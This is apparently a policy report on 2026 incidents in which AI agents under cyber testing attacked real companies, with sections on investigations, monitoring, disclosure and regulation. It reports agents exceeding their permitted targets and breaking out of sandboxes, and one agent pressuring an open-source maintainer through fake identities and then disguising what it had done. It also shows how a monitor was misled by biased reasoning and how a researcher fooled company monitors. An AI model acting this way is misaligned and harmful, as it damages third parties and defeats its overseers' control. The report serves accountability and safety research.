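Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all cyber tests the same day. It identified three incidents on July 24, the oldest dating from April, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

This first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic used AI agents for the search to save time, and they missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found this batch, which contained the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

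Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The second search makes it unlikely that Anthropic missed another break-in on this scale, especially since the search found all four known cases again. It is less informative about milder cases, which Anthropic did not count in its published result. The search also relied on one Claude model to judge the behaviour of others.

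### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were in a simulation, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models it had examined, an internal research model, had stopped without prompting.

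On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

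One reason for the change was a comparison with fresh copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed them the results of the original model's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the original model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could tell real systems from simulated ones, but mostly failed to do so when the answer would have interrupted its plan.

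Anthropic also re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen and had the model continue many times. In one case, it cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs.

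Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. It then stopped using its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. If it had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, more doubt should have led to fewer attacks before that point. A careful human tester would stop as soon as they seriously doubted that the target was simulated, whereas Mythos 5 had to be almost certain that it was real.

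Mythos 5 also became harder to stop once it had started. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of re-runs. It stopped in 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The re-runs also made the July account less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its good behaviour in the original incident seems to have been partly luck.

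Opus 4.7, by contrast, treated the company as real but acted as if it had permission to attack. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading pages or data. A direct message from the operator cut the share to zero.

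These experiments have weaknesses. A re-run starts from a transcript in which the model is already misbehaving, so the model may simply continue the pattern. Another model simulated many of the tool results, and AI graders classified the answers. Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5 for signs of unexpressed doubt, but considers those results inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

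Even so, the September explanation is much better supported than the July one. The strongest experiments compare a model's behaviour under different conditions, so they do not depend on its account of itself. There was also an operational failure, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But sealing them would only have hidden the models' recklessness.

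Two of the incidents might also have ended early if the models had been able to quit. Opus 4.6 tried to quit but could not. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

### Testing newer models

To test whether other models would behave the same way, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. An AI auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

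The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than some older ones, such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which caused severe harm in 21% and 22% of runs. This test therefore suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, not that Claude models are steadily improving.

A second set of tests gives better evidence of progress. Anthropic set ordinary software tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The older Sonnet 4.6 did worst, trying to get out in 70% of runs, followed by Mythos 5 at 59% and Opus 5 at 15%. Mythos 5.1 never tried. The tests also show that the problem extends beyond hacking exercises to ordinary software work.

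The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often customers' agents face impossible tasks with unclear limits. In every run with severe harm, the model had also correctly stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A model that attacks a system it correctly identifies as simulated might not attack a real one. But Mythos 5 wrongly gave the same justification during the real incident, so a model's statement that a target is fake gives little assurance that real systems are safe.

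Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that training on flawed tasks contributes to such behaviour, though it does not prove that such training caused the four incidents.

### What pre-release testing missed

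Anthropic's alignment tests before release did not show that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. Anthropic has now added such exercises, but expects that other gaps remain.

A choice Anthropic made during training probably also worsened the problem. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

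Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave out those tasks. It had worried that they made the model lazy, but no longer believes they were particularly to blame. In a later experiment, training on a wider set of such tasks reduced biased reasoning. The decision was understandable on the evidence available then, but it shows that a model can have a serious weakness even if its alignment score drops only slightly, when the tests do not cover the right situations.

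### Which safeguards would have worked

Anthropic ran several safeguards on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for test environments | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
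| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, once the model had described the harm | About 50% of actions flagged |

The classifiers had a perfect record, but they would have protected the outside companies only by making the test impossible. They would have stopped the exercises near the beginning, because the instructions themselves describe an attack. When Anthropic showed the classifiers only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the models reached the internet.

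Anthropic judges that auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, would have stopped most of the damage by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. It did badly on the internal research model, possibly because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. The new live monitor did best, but Anthropic built it after the incidents and with this kind of failure in mind.

The offline monitor's failure is the most worrying result. After reading Mythos 5's repeated statements that the environment was simulated, it classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Biased reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor that reads it. Developers could guard against this by running the monitor both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic has added another offline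 monitor that looks specifically for such incidents.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in all against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions similar to those of a real attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

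Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

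OpenAI (2026) described the other two actions, both from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the set-up did not work.

These figures give a rough idea of how often a model misbehaves when nothing blocks it. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The samples are small, and mistakes in some prompts led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

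Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents, but that report covers only the company's own four incidents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 disguised what it had done, and one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate and left behind accounts that later agents reused. Anthropic's September assessment excludes this test, which the company planned to study separately.

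Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets. AISI was already using finer network controls in its other tests, and accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved. The deception was less predictable, because AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

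### Irregular's other customers

Models from OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic's, attacked outsiders in Irregular's tests. OpenAI reported that one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another company. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems.

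Google's case became public last. In September, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Gemini reportedly took no information from them. Much less is public about what the Google and Meta models did than about what Claude did, so we cannot judge whether they showed the same biased reasoning.

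Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on an exercise in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's staff normally check invented names but missed this one because the site was not widely known. The exercise gave models the internal address of the intended target, and nearly all of them attacked only that target. Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

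Irregular argued that all the public disclosures up to then concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared cause does not make several attacks a single incident. He is right, and the shared name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7, but not the PyPI package or the internal research model's search for a new target. Irregular also gave no total number of incidents.

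Anthropic's explanation for missing the attacks is only partly convincing. It wrote that logs from hacking tests contain so much suspicious activity that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. But in a test that is supposed to have no internet access, any contact with a public address is a warning sign. Anthropic first filtered for such contact when it searched 481 million transcripts. Checking for it during the tests could have revealed the open connection much earlier.

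Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic's approach is better, because developers decide whether a contractor may run a model without its usual safeguards, and can insist on live monitoring. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta about its containment, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

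### Who noticed, and how fast

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR | September 9 |
| Three other Claude incidents | April or later | Anthropic searched old transcripts on July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
| Gemini | May | The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it | September |
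| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | July 25 to 28 | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Before July 29 | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | August 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Before August 5 | The press reported it and Meta confirmed it | August 5 |

AISI had by far the shortest known detection time. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Even so, the activity had gone on for up to three days. General network security caught it, because AISI had no monitor on the test itself.

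Anthropic took about three months to discover the oldest of the incidents it disclosed in July, and about seven months for the January one. It searched only because OpenAI had published its own incident, though it worked quickly once it started. Anthropic then told Irregular, which notified OpenAI of the website attack two days later. Without OpenAI's disclosure, several of these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

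Some of the outsiders reacted faster than the developers did. PyPI and an open-source project had not agreed to take part in a test, but PyPI's automatic security removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and a volunteer or employee of the project rejected the model's malicious code.

Other testers have started to check their records. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

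METR also agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR had not reported any findings when Anthropic published its September assessment, so the explanation for the models' misbehaviour is Anthropic's own. Outsiders can check part of that explanation using the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has released.

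### What developers now ask of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Besides the closed connection, stated targets and live monitor described earlier, Anthropic asks testers to do the following:

- Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and keep the keys to the model's API outside it.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
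- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access.

The last rule addresses a mistake in all four Claude incidents. A false statement that there is no internet gives a model a reason to dismiss whatever it finds there as fake, while an instruction still applies even if the connection is open. But instructions alone are a weak defence. AISI's prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, and agents still went beyond these limits. Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder after only three turns, and some of these runs lasted more than a thousand turns.

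Checking that a task is solvable should help more. Opus 4.6 and the internal research model started looking elsewhere after losing their targets, and Opus 4.7 did so after failing to find the hidden data. Testers can check this with little effort, but a target may still fail partway through a run, so models also need a working way to give up.

The main disagreement is over internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need it, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the danger. AISI will now require its staff to justify access each time, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring into its hacking tests. Anthropic will allow access when it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. This condition is sensible, but meeting it will depend on monitors that can recognise a real target even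 when the model's output describes it as fake.

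## What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

Most public information about the 2026 incidents comes from the developers whose agents caused them. Other people can check those accounts only if developers publish enough detail, give outside reviewers access or are legally required to report.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, cited earlier for its figures on missing safety evaluations, is the broadest survey of what companies publish about their agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept the 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025.

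To qualify for the list, an agent had to pursue a broad goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change files or other data, and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills, and it needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The list includes 12 chat products (among them Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

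Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, about matters such as approval, sandboxing and outside testing. Each researcher filled in their own set of fields for every agent, and a colleague checked every entry. The researchers ran no tests, and "none found" means only that they found nothing published.

Staufer and colleagues graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly work at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people make most decisions while designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email may start it. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way for a user to stop them. For 12 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no way to monitor usage beyond a notice that the user had reached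 a limit.

The index has eight safety fields for each of the 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 entries are blank. Companies had published no internal safety results for 25 agents, and only 9 agents had a documented sandbox. Only Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each. The business platforms had the most blanks, partly because their makers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and certificates. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agent platform but published neither the methods nor the results.

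Developers did not disclose more about highly autonomous agents. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% replied in some form, but the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. A company with good but undocumented safeguards could easily have pointed them out, so the lack of comments suggests that many of the blanks reflect missing safeguards. This is weak evidence, because a large company may ignore letters from academics.

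The index measures how much developers disclose about their agents, not how safe those agents are. A full row for Claude Code shows that Anthropic publishes a lot about it, but the earlier results on auto mode show that a well-documented safeguard can still miss many dangerous actions. The index also leaves out agents that only a developer's staff can use.

### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe the tests the developer ran on its abilities and behaviour. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Elsewhere in the paper they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.) For the rest, a reader has at best a card for the underlying model, and that card does not cover the tools,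 memory and permissions another company has added.

A system card also covers one model at one moment, usually its release, so it does not help much with models the developer never releases. Anthropic's periodic risk reports are meant to cover the company's internal models as well as its products, and they argue for an overall level of risk. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers events up to July 15 and describes "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release and that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

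In its August report, Anthropic admitted to problems that no outsider could have discovered. Its bioweapons classifiers had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to models through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also points to a case in which agents with unrestricted permissions and access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. He had been sceptical of the reports but now thinks they reveal a good deal that Anthropic did not have to publish.

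These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, although the classifier gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, points out. Publishing those weaknesses could help an attacker or a model trained on the report, but without them readers cannot judge how well the monitoring works.

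### Why "very low" became "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". The rating covers catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, copying itself out of the company or running unauthorised copies inside it. It excludes honest mistakes and careless code, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS would not affect the rating.

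Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It then breaks each part down in the same way:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is by definition the sum of the three parts, as Mowshowitz notes, so the rating depends entirely on the estimates for those parts.

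The most important estimate concerns what Anthropic calls covert capabilities. In its tests, the models were poor at reasoning through hard problems without writing the reasoning down, at keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. If that is right, a model with a harmful plan would probably reveal it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims depend on this estimate being right.

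Anthropic would have kept the rating at "very low" based on these arguments alone, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The change therefore does not mean that Anthropic had found a model with dangerous goals. A separate claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", would have ruled out a "very low" rating anyway.

Mowshowitz agrees that the higher rating is right but finds several of the arguments weak. His best objection is to the last term in the formula. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent the harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model in many situations. But if such misalignment is still unknown, it has already got past Anthropic's alignment tests and monitoring.

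Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards stop 90% of the harm from ordinary misbehaviour. If they worked equally well against a misaligned model that had passed every test, 10% of the harm would remain. If the model could evade the safeguards well enough to halve their effectiveness, they would stop only 45% of the harm, and 55% would remain. The risk would be 5.5 times as high, even though the probability of misalignment and the potential harm were unchanged.

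Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice a model behaving badly. The company relies partly on automated review of its logs, yet it went months without noticing the break-ins during its cyber tests. Claude had written openly about what it was doing, so the episode shows that even open misbehaviour can go unnoticed, but it does not disprove the claim that the models are poor at hiding.

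### METR's pilot with four developers

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, instead of waiting for each company's own report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote a public report.

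METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. However, they lacked the means to make it robust, so a company that investigated seriously would probably have found it and shut it down.

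METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits on hard tasks to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

METR found that company monitors caught many real cases of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and planning, and METR believes they would have raised the alarm almost at once if they had. The same attack would be much harder for a current model, because it has to write down most of its reasoning on hard problems.

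That reassurance depends on models continuing to reason in readable text, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face breach followed in July. It does not quite fit METR's definition, because staff had started the test in which those agents were running, though it fits the broader finding that agents could act together without permission but could not withstand a determined effort to stop them.

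METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the pilot before approving the use of its confidential information, without the public ever knowing. Readers therefore can't conclude anything from another developer's absence. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

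The companies could not veto the report itself, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But METR depends on their goodwill for access and writes that this affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so customers cannot learn from the report which of the four monitors its agents best.

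### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments, and tends to accept the rating but criticise the argument. In its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). However, it found several supporting claims weak, and worried that Claude might behave better when it suspected a test. METR was more confident in the rating because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR found that the section on automated AI research in the February risk report did not support its conclusion.

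The review most relevant to agents appeared on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument behind the "low" rating. Their best guess was that the rating was correct, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

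Agreement that the risk is "low" therefore hides a serious disagreement about why it is rated that way. If safeguards keep the risk down, it might stay low as models improve, provided the safeguards improve too, but if it is low only because models have limited capabilities, it will rise with each stronger model unless something else changes. A method that cannot detect higher risk will keep producing the same rating even if the risk rises.

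Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. However, the reviewers had only Anthropic's report to work from, so they could test its reasoning but not its facts.

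METR got much more access for its next assessment, but less of the evidence became public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

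A company has a legitimate reason to redact details of how it speeds up its research, since they could help rivals do the same. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But readers can't examine the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

### How independent the reviewers are

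Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals.

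Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties would often have to decline an audit.

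Recruitment adds to those ties. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was leaving the company to join METR. He argues that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses. His inside knowledge should make him a better investigator, but he will also be checking the work of former colleagues.

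Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which can demand records and penalise the bank. METR can only publish, and sometimes needs permission to do so. But the claim that METR provides no meaningful check is too strong. METR corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and publicly found Anthropic's case for its safety inadequate. Preparing transcripts for METR also led Anthropic to discover its fourth break-in. An invited reviewer can expose errors that the company is willing to have exposed, but offers much less protection against a company that wants to hide something.

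Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy in April so that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and he thinks it should next time.

### What the law requires

Three laws aim directly at the developers of the most capable models. This is how they stood in December 2026:

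| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| **Internal use** | Covered | Covered, on California's model | Covered mainly for models that are also on the EU market |
| **Tool access** | No specific limits | No specific limits | No specific limits, but the code makes tools part of the risk assessment |
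| **Monitoring** | Developer chooses its methods | Developer chooses its methods | Code requires monitoring after release, by methods the developer chooses |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| **Enforcer** | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
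| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk.

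The law covers internal agents unusually directly, but it requires an explanation and leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. A developer whose published framework does not require a sandbox could run agents without one and not break the law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that, he said, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Flexibility is valuable when safeguards change every few months, but it also lets a company keep its most demanding promises in a document the state does not enforce.

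SB 53 requires companies to report only four kinds of incident. The first is harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The second and third are a loss of control and a theft of model weights, if either kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

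The loss of PocketOS's database would fall well short of that threshold. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, but agents did falsify tool calls during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state could argue that the deception clause applied, and OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. The law should not leave room for that dispute when hundreds of agents have attacked another company.

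Reports that reach the state are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish an anonymised annual summary of them. Employees who report a catastrophic danger get legal protection, which may matter more to outsiders than the formal reports. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November relied on California's law against unfair business practices.

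New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. Its main additions are a shorter deadline for reports and a new office to oversee large developers. Neither imposes any requirements on those developers until January 2027.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice explains how to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in other ways. Signatories have to consider which tools a model can use and how people oversee it. They also have to bring in independent evaluators before release, although the code allows exceptions.

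The Commission has stronger powers than either American state. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, restrict a model's availability or order it off the market. But the Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and it largely exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes. Anthropic's Model 2 might therefore fall outside rules that apply to the weaker Mythos 5. The Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems do not apply yet.

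None of these laws specifies which folders a coding agent may edit, when it must ask for approval or what share of its activity the developer must monitor. That is defensible, since a rule written for the agents of 2025 would already be out of date. A law could still require developers to publish their miss rates, or the monitoring figures that GovAI has proposed, without dictating the safeguards. Congress might weaken the state laws. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of them, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

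### What an outsider can verify today

Outsiders can check the most about agents that anyone can buy. A customer can check whether the sandbox is on, which files the agent can reach and what it does after a refusal. Researchers can measure how often an automated reviewer misses dangerous actions, as Ji et al. and Yang et al. did without special access. They can also read the framework or harness code for 7 of the 30 agents in the index, including Codex, because the developers have published it. They cannot see the model's weights or the monitoring on the developer's servers.

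People and companies affected by an agent's actions can verify much less. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents have published, stable identifying details that websites can use to recognise them, and that 6 present themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Hugging Face used its own records to trace its intruder to OpenAI's package server, but a smaller company might not have been able to explain the break-in.

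Outsiders can examine a company's internal agents only if the company invites them to. Without an invitation, they can compare the company's statements over time, which sometimes reveals a problem, as when Anthropic withdrew much of its first explanation for its models' break-ins. They cannot check how many internal agents run without monitoring, how many alerts staff dismiss or how many incidents the company chooses not to disclose. The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage became public only because Rein and Kaufman had access to its systems.

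The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 produced the best example so far of an account that outsiders can check. The institute ran the test, held the records and published its own account of the incident, so Anthropic did not control whether the public heard of it. On October 23, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report by the institute, so readers can compare two analyses of the same behaviour. No outside body is in the same position to examine the agents that developers run for their own use.

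## Whether the practices amount to recklessness

In American criminal law, people are reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway without a good enough reason. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have used to write their criminal laws, describes a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Taking the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Oregon's definition has nearly the same wording (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025).

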